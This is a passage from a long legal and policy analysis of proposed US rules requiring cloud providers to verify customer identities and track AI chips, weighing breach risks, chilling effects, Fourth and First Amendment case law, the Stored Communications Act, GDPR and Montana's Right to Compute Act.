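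These cases show that the danger is real and that a company's own defenses may not be enough. The Coinbase thieves bribed people who already had access, and the Discord thieves broke in through a contractor. The cases don't show how often such files leak, because nobody has counted the companies that kept theirs safe. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition expects that hosting companies would have to hire verification vendors too. If hundreds of small hosts chose the same vendor, a single break-in there could expose the documents of all their customers.

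Stolen identity documents also do more lasting harm than stolen card numbers, because a bank can replace a card in a few days but people can't easily change their faces or home addresses. One security researcher told Krebs that the IDScan images could expose people hiding from violent partners or living in witness protection.

Defenders of identity checks reply that a provider can destroy the documents once it has checked them. CDT asked for the rule to require prompt destruction of Americans' documents. Krebs (2026), in *Lawmakers Probe Data Security at ID Verification Firms*, reports that IDScan's more expensive plans let customers store nothing from a scan. But new customers' accounts keep every record by default, and customers on the basic plan can't change that setting. A trade analyst's review of 26 vendors found that ten published nothing about how long they keep identity images.

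Deleting copies of identity documents is therefore a good answer only if the law requires it and auditors accept a lesser record, such as a note of the document's type and the date of the check. Illinois requires cannabis shops to scan every customer's identity document electronically but doesn't limit how long they keep the image. Even under a strict duty to delete, the cloud provider would still have a verified name attached to an account, which is less useful to an identity thief than a copy of the document but still valuable to a hostile government.

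### Whether checks put off lawful users

Lawyers call it a "chilling effect" when people give up lawful activities because they fear being watched or punished. Consumer Choice Center's *Overbearing KYC Identity Requirements for Cloud Providers Put Consumers at Risk* (2024) predicts that the Commerce rule would push "most Americans" away from domestic services, but offers no evidence for an effect that large. The group describes itself as an independent consumer advocate, and its comment doesn't name its funders. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition predicts only that some users would give up a service, lie about who they are or move to a foreign provider. It expects the harshest effect on people under repressive governments who rely on VPNs and similar tools.

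Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016), the best-known study of chilling effects, examined Wikipedia traffic before and after Edward Snowden revealed the National Security Agency's internet surveillance in June 2013. Penney chose articles on 48 topics that the Department of Homeland Security tracks on social media, such as "jihad" and "Al Qaeda", and compared their monthly views over 32 months. The articles drew between 2.2 and 3 million views a month before the revelations, according to The Next Web (2016), and fewer than 2 million afterward. Using a statistical model, Penney estimated the immediate drop at more than 30 percent. He also ran the analysis on all Wikipedia articles to check whether readers were simply using the site less, according to The Signpost's *Recent research* (2017).

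The Wikipedia comparison is fairly strong evidence that people avoid lawful reading when they think a government is watching, although it can't rule out a separate decline in public interest in terrorism. It is weaker evidence that identity checks would deter people from renting servers. Wikipedia didn't ask its readers for identification, and they presumably feared that an agency could see what they read. A cloud identity check reveals who rents a machine, but not what is on it. The effect would carry over mainly to people who expect the check to lead to something more intrusive.

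Laws that require adult websites to check visitors' ages offer a closer comparison. By January 2026, 25 American states had such laws in force, and 16 of them explicitly required government identification, according to *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* (2026). In *Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (2026), Lang, Listyg and colleagues measured the effect with Google search data. They compared states that passed a law with a weighted mix of states that hadn't, to estimate what people would have searched for without the law. Three months after the laws passed, searches for the largest site that complied were down 51 percent, while searches for a large site that ignored the laws were up 48.1 percent and searches for VPNs were up 23.6 percent.

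Searches are only a rough measure of visits, although the researchers found the two were closely related for these sites. Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, tracked individuals' browsing instead. For every 100 hours people had spent on top adult sites before the restrictions, about 50 were on sites that never complied, so nothing changed there. Of the other 50, people spent about 30 on the same sites through VPNs, moved 10 to sites that hadn't complied, and gave up 10.

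So people kept up about four-fifths of the activity that the restrictions affected. But this doesn't show how many people refuse to prove their identity. Brown and colleagues note that the laws led prominent sites, including Pornhub, to block everyone in those states. Many visitors never had the chance to show a license, and the drop that Lang and colleagues measured may partly reflect this.

For small servers, most determined users would probably move elsewhere rather than give up, as India's experience with VPN companies suggests. A blogger can rent a cheap server from a host in another country within minutes. CDT warned that foreign customers might end up with less secure services. A company that needs thousands of AI chips has far fewer alternatives, and would be unlikely to abandon a project worth millions of dollars because a provider asked for its registration papers.

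### Papers, foreigners and small providers

A driver's license can't prove that someone is American under the Commerce proposal, because foreign visitors can get one too. CDT concluded that a US passport or a green card would do, and possibly a birth certificate. The proposal also allowed checks without documents but didn't explain what would count. A cautious provider might therefore treat an American with no passport as a foreigner and keep a file on that person for two years after the account closed. CDT doesn't estimate how many people this would affect, but people who can't easily pay for a passport or get the papers needed to apply would have the most to lose.

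Foreigners had less protection because the rule required providers to keep records on them even if no one suspected them of anything. CDT called this disproportionate and inconsistent with European privacy law, which often requires companies to delete personal data they no longer use. It wanted providers to keep less data for less time. Voci proposed limiting the checks to customers from "countries of concern", or at least exempting those from allied countries and major trading partners. Either change would help American companies sell to Europe, but Chinese and Iranian dissidents would still be checked because of their nationality.

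Small providers complained mainly about cost. The Commerce Department estimated that each check would take 20 minutes and cost $39. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition countered with a 2022 survey of global banks, in which one customer review cost $500 to $4,500 and took 31 to 210 days. Banks are a poor comparison. The coalition's figures imply that a bank's compliance team completed at most about eight reviews per employee a month, which suggests the clients were complicated companies rather than individuals renting a $5 server. Voci, arguing against the same rule, tells the government not to compare banks' identity checks with those proposed for cloud providers. The industry can't reasonably use banks to estimate costs while objecting to the government using them as a model.

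The coalition's estimate of the setup cost is more persuasive. One member calculated that a smaller company would need at least a year of engineering work and more than $1 million. The estimate comes from an interested party, but a fixed cost of any size hurts small companies more. A $1 million cost works out to $1 per customer for a company with a million customers, but $200 per customer for one with 5,000, which could be more than a hobbyist spends on a server in a year. Fines of up to $250,000 per violation would also give a small host a strong reason to demand more documents than the law required.

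Voci asked that, if Commerce insisted on identity checks, it lighten the duties according to a provider's size, products and risk. Exempting small providers would save them money, but hackers could then rent from them. Checking only customers who rent more than a set amount of computing would spare individuals at every provider.

### What is left for very large customers

Such a threshold removes most of the privacy objection. Renting the 758 H100s needed to reach the limit in the November 2026 export rule costs at least $800,000 a month. Before renting out that much hardware, a provider will normally want a signed contract and some assurance that the customer can pay, so it already knows the company's name and who signs for it. A small host with no customers of that size would not have to set up customer verification. Providers would keep records on a few companies instead of millions of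 people, and they could confirm most of what they need from company registers without collecting passports.

Ownership is the main exception. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition reports that providers rarely, if ever, ask who owns a customer, and that companies guard this information closely. A contract and a credit check may not reveal a company's investors, so providers would have to collect new information to identify them. A thief who stole it could learn who is quietly financing an AI company. That could seriously harm the business, but it would expose far fewer people than the theft of stored driver's licenses.

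Resellers are harder to deal with. A company that rents 1,000 chips and sublets them one at a time is a very large customer whose own customers may all be weekend users. Checking only the reseller would keep those users anonymous, but it would also let a banned company rent chips through the reseller. If the cloud provider has to find out who is using the chips, the reseller will have to ask its weekend users for their names.

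## What search and records law allows the government to see

American law distinguishes sharply between requiring a company to keep records and requiring it to hand them over. Congress or an agency can usually order a cloud provider to record who its customers are and keep the list for years. Officials normally need legal process to see the list, meaning a formal demand that the company can contest or that a judge has approved. A reporting duty removes that step, because the company must send the information without officials having to justify a request.

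The government can use several kinds of legal process to obtain information, and some require more justification than others. A prosecutor or agency can often issue a subpoena, an order to produce documents, without asking a judge first. A warrant requires a judge to find probable cause, meaning a fair probability that the search will turn up evidence of a crime. The Fourth Amendment to the Constitution, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures, sets the minimum protection, and Congress can add more by statute.

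### Bank records

The distinction between keeping records and handing them over was central to a lawsuit over the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970. Under that Act, the Treasury made banks record their customers' identities, copy checks for more than $100 and report cash transactions over $10,000 to the tax authorities. Bankers, depositors and the American Civil Liberties Union sued, arguing that a bank copying checks on the government's orders was seizing its customers' records as the government's agent.

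In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Supreme Court rejected that argument by six votes to three. It held that keeping the records was not a search or seizure, because officials could get them only through existing legal process and the bank was a party to every transaction recorded. The Court also upheld the reporting requirement, because companies have no absolute right to secrecy and the requirement covered only "abnormally large transactions in currency". It did not decide whether the reports violated customers' rights, because none of the depositors claimed to have made a $10,000 cash transaction.

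Justice Powell, joined by Justice Blackmun, agreed only because the Treasury's rules were much narrower than the Act allowed. He warned that a significant extension would raise difficult constitutional questions, since financial transactions can reveal a person's associations and beliefs. Without them, the majority would have had only four of nine votes. *Shultz* is therefore good authority for letting a cloud provider keep identity files and reasonable authority for reports on a few very large customers, but it gives much less support to reports on every customer.

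Two years later, in *United States v. Miller*, the Supreme Court considered the case of a man accused of possessing untaxed whiskey. Prosecutors had used allegedly defective subpoenas to get his checks and other records from two banks, which kept them because of the Bank Secrecy Act. The Court held that he had no Fourth Amendment interest in the records because he had voluntarily given the information to the banks, a rule lawyers call the third-party doctrine. According to the decision's official summary, it made no difference that the law had required the banks to keep the records. In 1979 the Court applied the same reasoning to the phone numbers a person dials.

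Under *Miller*, a cloud customer probably has no constitutional claim over the name, card number and monthly bill in a provider's files. An official who obtained them improperly might have broken a statute or violated the provider's rights, but probably would not have violated the customer's Fourth Amendment rights.

### Hotel registers

A hotel register is the closest match to a cloud provider's customer list. Los Angeles required hotels to record each guest's name, address, vehicle, method of payment, and arrival and departure dates, and keep the records for 90 days. Guests who paid cash, arrived without a reservation or stayed less than 12 hours also had to show photo identification. Police could inspect the register whenever they asked, and an owner who refused faced up to six months in jail and a $1,000 fine.

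In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down the inspections of hotel registers because owners could not have a neutral decision-maker review a demand before they faced a penalty. The ruling left in place the duty to keep the registers, which the hotels had not challenged. It also gave the city an easy way to fix the problem. An officer could issue an administrative subpoena, typically a simple form that doesn't require probable cause, and a hotel that suspected harassment could ask for a review. The Court expected such challenges to be rare.

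A cloud rule that let Commerce officials open customer files on demand, with fines for refusal, would have the same defect as the hotel-registry ordinance struck down in *Patel*. But *Patel* protects the hotel rather than its guests, so cloud customers would have to rely on their provider to invoke it. A large provider might pay lawyers to resist a demand for a customer's records, but a small host has little reason to do so for someone who pays $5 a month.

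The government could try to use an exception for "closely regulated" industries, in which officials can sometimes inspect businesses without prior review. In *Patel*, the Court counted only four such industries: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and automobile junkyards. Officials might argue that renting out enough computing power to train a frontier model is as dangerous as selling guns. But the Court also looks for a history of close government oversight, which ordinary cloud companies don't have. A data center that operates under an export license would fit the exception more easily.

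### Phone locations

Two Supreme Court rulings about mobile phones, *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) and *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), have narrowed the third-party doctrine. In *Carpenter*, police investigating robberies of Radio Shack stores ordered a phone company, without a warrant, to hand over a week of records showing which cell sites a suspect's phone had connected to. The Court held that this was a search, because the records revealed far more than bank records do and because people who carry a phone aren't really choosing to share their movements.

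Chatrie's case began with a 2019 credit union robbery in Midlothian, Virginia. Police got a warrant ordering Google to provide data on every phone within 150 meters during the hour around the robbery. Google supplied anonymous data on 19 users, then more data on nine of them, and finally the names of three, including Okello Chatrie. On June 29, 2026, six of the nine justices agreed that this was a search, even though no user's data covered more than two hours. The Court did not decide whether the warrant was valid, so police can still seek warrants of this kind.

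The Court's reasoning matters more to cloud customers than the result. The majority compared Google's location histories to emails, documents and photographs, which users reasonably regard as their own even when stored on Google's servers. Letting officials read the files on a rented server without a warrant would be hard to reconcile with that comparison, although it was not part of the holding. *Shultz* doesn't help the government either, because a customer's code and data are not records of a transaction with the provider.

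Justice Gorsuch, who agreed with the result but not the reasoning, asked whether the majority meant to give the third-party doctrine "a quiet burial". The majority distinguished *Miller* without overruling it, so bank records remain unprotected for now. Courts disagree about how far the doctrine extends to digital records. Fallon, a lawyer at Robinson+Cole, notes that before *Chatrie*, Pennsylvania's highest court found that users generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in their Google searches.

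The access log that the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would have required is a harder case. A single entry, with an IP address and a time, is much like a dialed telephone number, but several years of entries form a history of someone's work, which is closer to the location history in *Carpenter*. The Supreme Court has not ruled on such logs, and a customer's chances of winning a challenge would probably depend on how much the log revealed about a person rather than a company.

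### A chip is more like a shipping container

Legally, a data-center chip's location is much more like a shipping container's than a phone's. In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), officers hid a radio beeper in a drum of chemicals and used it to help follow a car from Minnesota to Wisconsin. The Court held that this was not a search, because anyone could have watched the car on public roads. A year later, in *United States v. Karo*, it held that using a beeper to learn what was inside a private home was a search.

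Data center chips don't sit in a home or travel with a person to places such as a doctor's office. Pings also give a much less precise location than the phone records in *Carpenter*. A circle with a radius of 1,000 kilometers is about 300,000 times the size of the largest area to which those records narrowed the suspect's position. That imprecision wouldn't decide a case alone, since the Court in *Chatrie* refused to make protection depend on how much officials learn. It matters more that pings locate a company's equipment rather than track a person's movements.

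The answer would change for a chip in a laptop, which goes home with its owner. The June 2026 version of the Chip Security Act avoids the strongest Fourth Amendment objection because it covers only products for data centers.

An American chip owner could also make a property argument. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), a majority held that police conducted a search when they attached a GPS tracker to a suspect's car. Compulsory firmware that adds a location check to a chip the owner has already bought is somewhat similar. The argument is weaker if the chip already had the function when it was sold, or if the owner accepted it as a condition of an export license.

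### The Stored Communications Act

Congress has given cloud customers some of the protection that *Miller* denied to bank depositors. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 covers emails and other data held by service providers. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Governmental Action Under the Stored Communications Act (SCA)* (2022) explains that the Act generally bars providers from sharing communications but allows exceptions, such as when the government compels disclosure. The Act also restricts what providers can tell the government about their customers.

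CDT told the Commerce Department that section 7.308, which required reports on foreigners' large training runs, would force providers to break this law. Its argument has five steps:

1. The Act covers "remote computing services", which offer computer storage or processing to the public over a communications system. Many of the cloud companies in the Commerce proposal fit that definition.
2. These companies can't give the government a customer's name, address or payment details without a subpoena, court order or warrant, unless an exception applies.
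3. Section 7.308 would have required them to send such details in routine reports, without any legal process.
4. No exception fits. The customers have not consented, and the emergency exception requires an imminent risk of death or serious injury.
5. The proposal relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), whose general terms can't override a detailed and specific privacy statute.

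For the last step, CDT cites an April 2024 *Lawfare* article by Robert Litt and Richard Salgado, who both know the government's side well. Litt had been the top lawyer at the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, and Salgado had worked on computer crime at the Justice Department before joining Google.

CDT adds that the government may need a court order, not just a subpoena, to get the IP address records. It does not have this objection to the identity program, because the Stored Communications Act restricts what providers disclose but not what they keep.

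The best reply to the Center for Democracy and Technology is that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) is less general than the group suggests. The 1977 statute lets the president respond to a declared national emergency by regulating transactions in which foreigners have an interest, and it expressly allows him to require records and reports about those transactions. A government lawyer could argue that IEEPA is the more specific law on foreign transactions, even if the Stored Communications Act is more specific on cloud records.

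CDT still has the better argument. Congress passed the Stored Communications Act later, and the Act's list of when a provider may disclose customer records does not include reports under emergency powers. No court has ruled on the question, though. The Commerce Department would normally have answered the objection in a final rule, but it appears never to have issued one.

Commerce could have tried to avoid the problem by requiring providers to get each customer's consent to the reports, but a court might doubt that consent was genuine if every American provider had to demand it. By contrast, a company that wants its data center to obtain an export license has its own reason to let the data center name it in the application. Reports that gave only totals, such as the number of very large foreign training runs, would also be safer because they wouldn't identify anyone.

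Another weakness was the wording of section 7.308, which covered large models with "potential capabilities" that "could be used" for malicious activity, including producing disinformation. CDT argued that almost any large model would qualify, even one that only generates images. Until Commerce set its planned technical thresholds, the duty looked much less limited than the $10,000 cash-reporting requirement that the Court upheld in *Shultz*.

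The government can still investigate a suspicious customer with a subpoena in a criminal case or, in a terrorism or espionage case, with a national security letter, which the FBI can issue without a judge. Both require a particular investigation, whereas routine reports would cover customers nobody suspected.

### The limits of emergency powers

IEEPA is also an uncertain basis for a permanent system. To use its powers, the president has to declare an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad, and the powers apply only to property and transactions in which foreigners have an interest. IEEPA fits a rule about foreign hackers fairly well, but it would not support compulsory identity checks on every American who rents a server.

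The 2024 proposal would also have let Commerce use "special measures" to make a provider close or refuse an account if the customer was a malicious hacker or came from a country with a history of sponsoring hacking. Allison and Triolo warned that if the government appeared to overuse IEEPA, someone might challenge the statute in court and endanger the sanctions system that depends on it. The November 2026 rule on remote access avoids this risk because BIS based it on export-control law, which doesn't require a declared emergency.

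### Foreigners and European law

Foreigners outside the United States have much weaker constitutional protection. In *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990), the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment did not apply when American agents searched a Mexican citizen's homes in Mexico. A Malaysian company would therefore be very unlikely to succeed in a Fourth Amendment challenge to pings to chips in Kuala Lumpur. The law is less clear when a foreigner's records are on a server in Virginia. But in *Shultz* the Court gave Congress more latitude to require reports on cross-border transactions. Section 702, a foreign-intelligence law, also already lets agencies collect foreigners' communications from American companies without individual warrants.

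The Stored Communications Act protects customers regardless of nationality. In *Suzlon Energy v. Microsoft* (2011), a federal appeals court applied the wider Electronic Communications Privacy Act, which includes it, to an Indian citizen's emails. CDT's argument therefore holds even though section 7.308 covered only foreigners.

European customers also have rights under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. A company needs a legal ground to process personal data, and an American regulation doesn't count as a "legal obligation" that provides one. An American demand isn't enough by itself to justify sending the data to the US government either. A provider would have to find another ground in the GDPR or risk a fine of up to 4 percent of its worldwide turnover.

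In December 2013 the US government served Microsoft with a warrant for emails on a server in Dublin, and the company refused to hand them over. The government argued that the warrant was valid because Microsoft could retrieve the emails from inside the United States (Daskal 2017, *Access to Data Across Borders*). Congress settled the issue in 2018 with the CLOUD Act, which covers data that American providers hold abroad. Allison and Triolo recall a political backlash in France and think cloud identity rules could give European activists another reason to challenge data transfers to the United States.

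One proposal would have AI developers report large training runs to their own governments, which would then share selected information with each other. American cloud companies would confirm that a customer had notified its government but would not routinely send the details to the U.S. government. This would suit a French company worried about its trade secrets and remove much of the legal conflict.

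The GDPR protects people, not companies, so a report about that French company's training run would raise few problems under it, except where the report named staff or owners. Identity files on every French hobbyist would raise many more.

### What is lawful and what is wise

Several of the designs are probably lawful under existing powers, leaving aside claims that computing is protected speech. Commerce can attach location checks to export licenses and, under the November rule, require data centers to investigate who owns their customers. It could probably also revive the identity program for foreign customers, as long as providers kept the files and officials used legal process to obtain them.

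Other designs need new legislation from Congress. Routine reports that name cloud customers need a clear exception to the Stored Communications Act. Having a state collect the reports wouldn't avoid this problem, because the Act also restricts disclosures to state agencies. Identity checks on all American customers need a legal basis other than IEEPA, and BIS would need something like the Remote Access Security Act to control rentals of chips that have never left the country.

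Courts would probably strike down an act of Congress that gave officials on-demand access to customer files, with penalties for refusal and no chance of review. They would probably also strike down one that let officials inspect the contents of every American customer's work without suspicion. It is harder to predict how they would rule on a law that sent every customer's access log to the government, but that is the kind of extension that worried Justice Powell.

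A lawful design can still be a bad idea. The identity program is on firmer legal ground than section 7.308, but it would have affected far more people. The Fourth Amendment also restrains only the government, so it would not protect a customer if a thief stole a copy of their passport from a provider.

Google's response to location warrants protected its users more than the ruling in *Chatrie* did. The company received 982 such warrants in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. In July 2025, almost a year before the ruling, it moved users' location histories from its servers to their own devices, and it says it can no longer answer these warrants. A cloud provider could similarly protect its customers by deleting access logs once it no longer needs them, but the 2024 proposal would have prevented this for foreign customers.

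## Code as speech and the claimed right to compute

The Fourth Amendment limits how officials can find out what people compute. Many open-source developers and libertarians look for stronger protection in the First Amendment, which forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech", arguing that "code is speech". The slogan combines three claims. The first is that the text of a program is speech, so the government can rarely stop anyone from publishing it. The second, which is stronger, is that the Constitution also protects running the program. The third and strongest is that people have a right to acquire the computing power to run it. Courts have largely accepted the first claim, but chip tracking and customer verification apply to hardware and cloud rentals, so objectors need the other two.

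### The encryption cases

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein devised an encryption method called Snuffle. He described it in a paper and two short programs, and asked the State Department whether he needed a license to publish them. The department replied that Snuffle was a munition and that he would need a license to "export" it. Under the rules that the Commerce Department later took over, posting an encryption program online could count as exporting it. Bernstein sued, and in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), a Ninth Circuit appeals panel ruled for him by two votes to one.

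The ruling concerned source code, the version of a program that people write and read. A computer can't run source code until another program translates it into object code, a string of ones and zeros. The judges found that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations. Snuffle was a good example, because Bernstein had left out a component it needed to encrypt anything. The government argued that source code differs from a recipe or a blueprint because it can control a machine. The judges replied that expression doesn't lose its protection just because it has some practical function. In a footnote they declined to decide whether object code is speech.

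The judges struck down the licensing rules as a prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before publishing. Officials could refuse a license whenever they thought an export might conflict with national security or foreign policy. They had 90 days to decide or refer the application to the president, who had no deadline, and applicants couldn't challenge a refusal in court. The judges contrasted these rules with a general building permit law, which rarely gives officials a chance to censor anyone, although a city could misuse it against a newspaper that wants a new printing plant.

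Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website to show students how computers work. The Commerce Department told him he could export a printed chapter of his textbook without a license but would need one for an electronic copy if it contained controlled software. He sued and lost in the trial court, but the Sixth Circuit reversed that decision in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) and held that the First Amendment protects source code. The court added that a program's function still matters when a court weighs the government's reasons for a restriction, and that national security can outweigh the interest in free exchange. It sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules were valid.

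Neither case produced a final ruling on those rules. The Ninth Circuit withdrew the *Bernstein* opinion when it agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. In 2002 a government lawyer told the trial judge that officials would not enforce several of the remaining restrictions, and the judge dismissed the case. Junger settled his case after the appeal. In an account reproduced in LinuxSecurity's *Impact of Bernstein Cryptography Case Dismissal on Software Rights*, he said he didn't want to risk the victory he already had. The *Bernstein* opinion, the more famous of the two, therefore has no legal force, and *Junger* binds only the federal courts of four states.

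A recent case about 3D-printed guns shows that the law on code as speech remains unsettled. New Jersey made it a crime to give computer files for 3D-printing firearms to anyone who isn't a licensed manufacturer, and Defense Distributed, which publishes such files, challenged the law. A third appeals court, the Third Circuit, ruled for the state in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) explains that the judges accepted that code can be speech but found that the company hadn't offered enough facts to show that its code was expressive. The court refused a rehearing in April, as Knapp (2026) reported in *Third Circuit won't revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*. In August, Defense Distributed and Second Amendment Foundation (2026) petitioned the Supreme Court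 to decide whether the First Amendment covers "communicative computer code without more". If the Third Circuit is right, a developer has to show that people use a particular program to communicate with each other.

### Whether a model's weights are speech

AI developers usually have model weights to publish as well as source code. The weights, which make up most of a finished model, are a list of billions of numbers that nobody wrote by hand. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights are unprotected because they mostly function as instructions to machines. A programmer can read a short training program in a few minutes, but even an expert learns almost nothing from looking at the weights it produces. Trevino and Nikolich (2026), in *Securing the Weights*, also conclude that weights should not get First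 Amendment protection.

In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) think that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used in training but not the weights, and that it doesn't cover hardware at all. They have a stake in the answer, since Scher is also the lead author of the draft treaty that would license large training runs. They also overstate their case when they write that the Ninth Circuit refused to protect object code, because the judges left that question open. Still, their distinction between training programs and weights fits both encryption rulings, because the judges in those cases protected source code as something people read.

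Rozenshtein allows for exceptions. He accepts that someone might publish weights as a protest against AI regulation, and that a ban on distributing them could violate the rights of people who want to use the model. Similarly, the government couldn't ban a video game just because nobody reads its object code. But he points out that most people use AI models through the cloud and never need the weights.

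### Publishing, research or conduct

Suppose a volunteer team writes a training program, runs it for a week on 64 rented H100s, and posts the model online with a paper. The program and the paper are probably speech, but running the program is harder to classify.

AI researchers test their ideas by training models, and a scientist who is allowed to publish a method but not to try it has lost much of the freedom to do research. Regulating the materials of speech can also violate the First Amendment. In *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on paper and ink that fell mainly on a few large newspapers. A lawyer for an AI developer could compare chips to ink, and a high computing threshold to the exemption that spared smaller newspapers.

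The comparison to Minnesota's ink tax works only against some rules. The tax singled out the press, whereas a rule covering anyone who rents 1,000 chips would apply equally to a chatbot developer and a company simulating oil fields, which makes it more like a building permit. Section 7.308 of the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal was a little closer to the ink tax because it required reports on large AI training runs but not on other large computing jobs.

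If every activity that teaches somebody something were speech, the First Amendment would cover nearly everything. Rozenshtein quotes the law professor Orin Kerr, who pointed out that the best way to explain a new padlock may be to hand someone one. That doesn't make selling padlocks speech. Training a model is likewise probably conduct, even if researchers do it to learn something they will later publish, and renting the chips is an ordinary purchase.

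Using a finished model has a stronger claim to protection. TechFreedom, a think tank skeptical of technology regulation, argues in *AI Outputs Are Protected by the First Amendment* that a model's answers are information the public has a constitutional right to receive. Mark and Scher think courts will probably protect text that people produce with a model as their own speech, much as they protect speech made with other tools. A rule that cut off access to chatbots would therefore be easier to challenge than one that required a developer to identify itself before a training run.

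A rule that banned or classified AI research would be even easier to challenge. The draft treaty's restrictions on research into better algorithms would apply to papers and conversations as well as machines. Mark and Scher conclude that classifying research would be a prior restraint, which courts presume unconstitutional. To justify it, the government would have to show that publication threatened direct, immediate and irreparable harm. Regulating large computing clusters is legally safer than restricting research on how to use smaller ones.

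### How closely a court would examine an identity check

The test a court applies to a law depends on whether and how the law restricts speech. Under strict scrutiny, which usually applies to laws that target a message, the government must use the least restrictive means of serving a compelling interest, and it usually loses. Under intermediate scrutiny, the law must serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and must not burden substantially more speech than necessary. Laws that restrict no protected speech need only a rational basis, a test they nearly always pass.

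The closest Supreme Court ruling on identity checks concerns a Texas law that requires commercial websites to verify visitors' ages if more than a third of their content is sexual material harmful to minors. In *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025), the Court upheld the law 6–3 under intermediate scrutiny. It reasoned that states may keep such material from children, that checking ages is an ordinary way to do so, and that adults have no First Amendment right to avoid the check. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites* (2025) notes that the Court had applied a stricter test to a similar federal law in 2004.

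A government lawyer could adapt this reasoning to the cloud by arguing that if the United States may lawfully refuse advanced computing to a Chinese military contractor, a provider must know who its customers are to enforce the refusal. But *Paxton* depends on the fact that children have no right to see the material. A blogger renting a small server isn't seeking anything the government may withhold from people because of their age, and the Court has long protected anonymous pamphlets. *Paxton* therefore shows that an identity check can be a modest, incidental burden on speech, but not that the government can demand identification before people publish whatever they like.

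The other important precedent is the Supreme Court's decision in *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021). California required charities to give the state attorney general the names and addresses of their major donors, generally those who gave more than $5,000 in a year. About 60,000 charities renewed their registrations annually. The state wanted the lists to investigate fraud but hardly ever used them to start an investigation, and it could have asked for a particular charity's list when it suspected fraud. The majority struck down the requirement because it deterred people from joining together for a cause and was not narrowly tailored to catching fraud. It made no difference that the state didn't intend to publish the names.

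The Court's test, which it called "exacting scrutiny", requires a good fit between the demand for names and an important interest, but not the least restrictive means. The law firm Gibson Dunn (2021) notes that only three justices chose that test, while another preferred strict scrutiny and two left the choice open.

*Bonta* applies most naturally when a customer list reveals who supports a cause. A company that hosts websites for activists may have such a list, but a data center that rents chips to drug companies doesn't. A rule would also be much harder to defend if it sent every customer's name to the government. Under the Commerce proposal's identity program, the provider would have kept the names until officials asked for them, which is roughly the alternative California should have used in that case.

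The test would therefore depend on the design:

- **Large rentals.** A rule like BIS's November 2026 limit, which applies to companies based on their headquarters and the capacity they rent, would probably need only a rational basis. A cautious court might use intermediate scrutiny, and the rule would probably survive that too. Most of the companies it restricts are foreign, and the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organizations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights.
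- **Identity checks on every server customer.** These would probably face intermediate scrutiny, because many customers rent servers in order to publish. The government could point to hacking as an important interest. It would have more trouble explaining why someone with a $5 website has to be in the files, and under the reasoning in *Junger* it would need evidence that the checks actually reduce the harm.
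- **Duties that depend on what a model might say.** Section 7.308 mentioned disinformation among the dangerous uses of large models. A duty that applied because a model could produce a disfavored kind of political message would risk strict scrutiny.

No court has yet ruled on a cloud identity rule under the First Amendment, so these are predictions.

### Montana's right to compute

Because the First Amendment offers so little protection for buying or renting chips, some libertarians want legislatures to protect these activities. Montana's governor signed the first such law, the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), on April 16, 2025. It applies to government actions that restrict people's ability "to privately own or make use of computational resources for lawful purposes" and so infringe their rights to property and free expression. Such restrictions must be "demonstrably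 necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". This test is close to strict scrutiny and applies whether or not the computing involves speech.

The act defines computational resources broadly, covering hardware, software, sensors, networks and cryptography, and analog tools as well as digital ones. A compelling interest must be "of the highest order" and one the government can't achieve by less restrictive means. The act lists four examples: requiring a risk management policy for AI-controlled critical infrastructure, addressing fraud and deception, protecting people from those who knowingly distribute harmful deepfakes, and dealing with nuisances from data centers. The list is not exhaustive, so the state could argue that stopping cyberattacks is also a compelling interest.

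If the city of Billings ordered local data centers to identify everyone who rents a server, a provider could sue, and the city would have to prove that it needed names from all customers instead of only those it suspected. The city might answer that keeping a record doesn't restrict anyone's computing. That argument would be weak if the provider had to turn away customers who refused to give their names, because the act's definition of a government action includes any "condition", "test" or "permit" that restricts use. The definition refers to use by an owner or the owner's "invitees", so a court would also have to decide whether a paying cloud customer is an invitee.

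The act is less secure than a constitutional right because a later legislature can amend or repeal it. Courts also don't have to accept the legislature's finding that the state constitution already contains a right to use computers. While the act was still a bill, legislators replaced its requirement that AI-controlled infrastructure have shutdown capabilities with a requirement for a risk management policy.

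Montana's act also can't block a federal rule. It restrains only state and local governments and expressly leaves federal law alone. The Constitution's Supremacy Clause makes valid federal law override conflicting state law, so no state law could exempt a data center in Billings from a valid BIS rule. Right-to-compute laws could stop a state from copying California's vetoed Senate Bill 1047, but they don't protect against the federal measures that worry most objectors.

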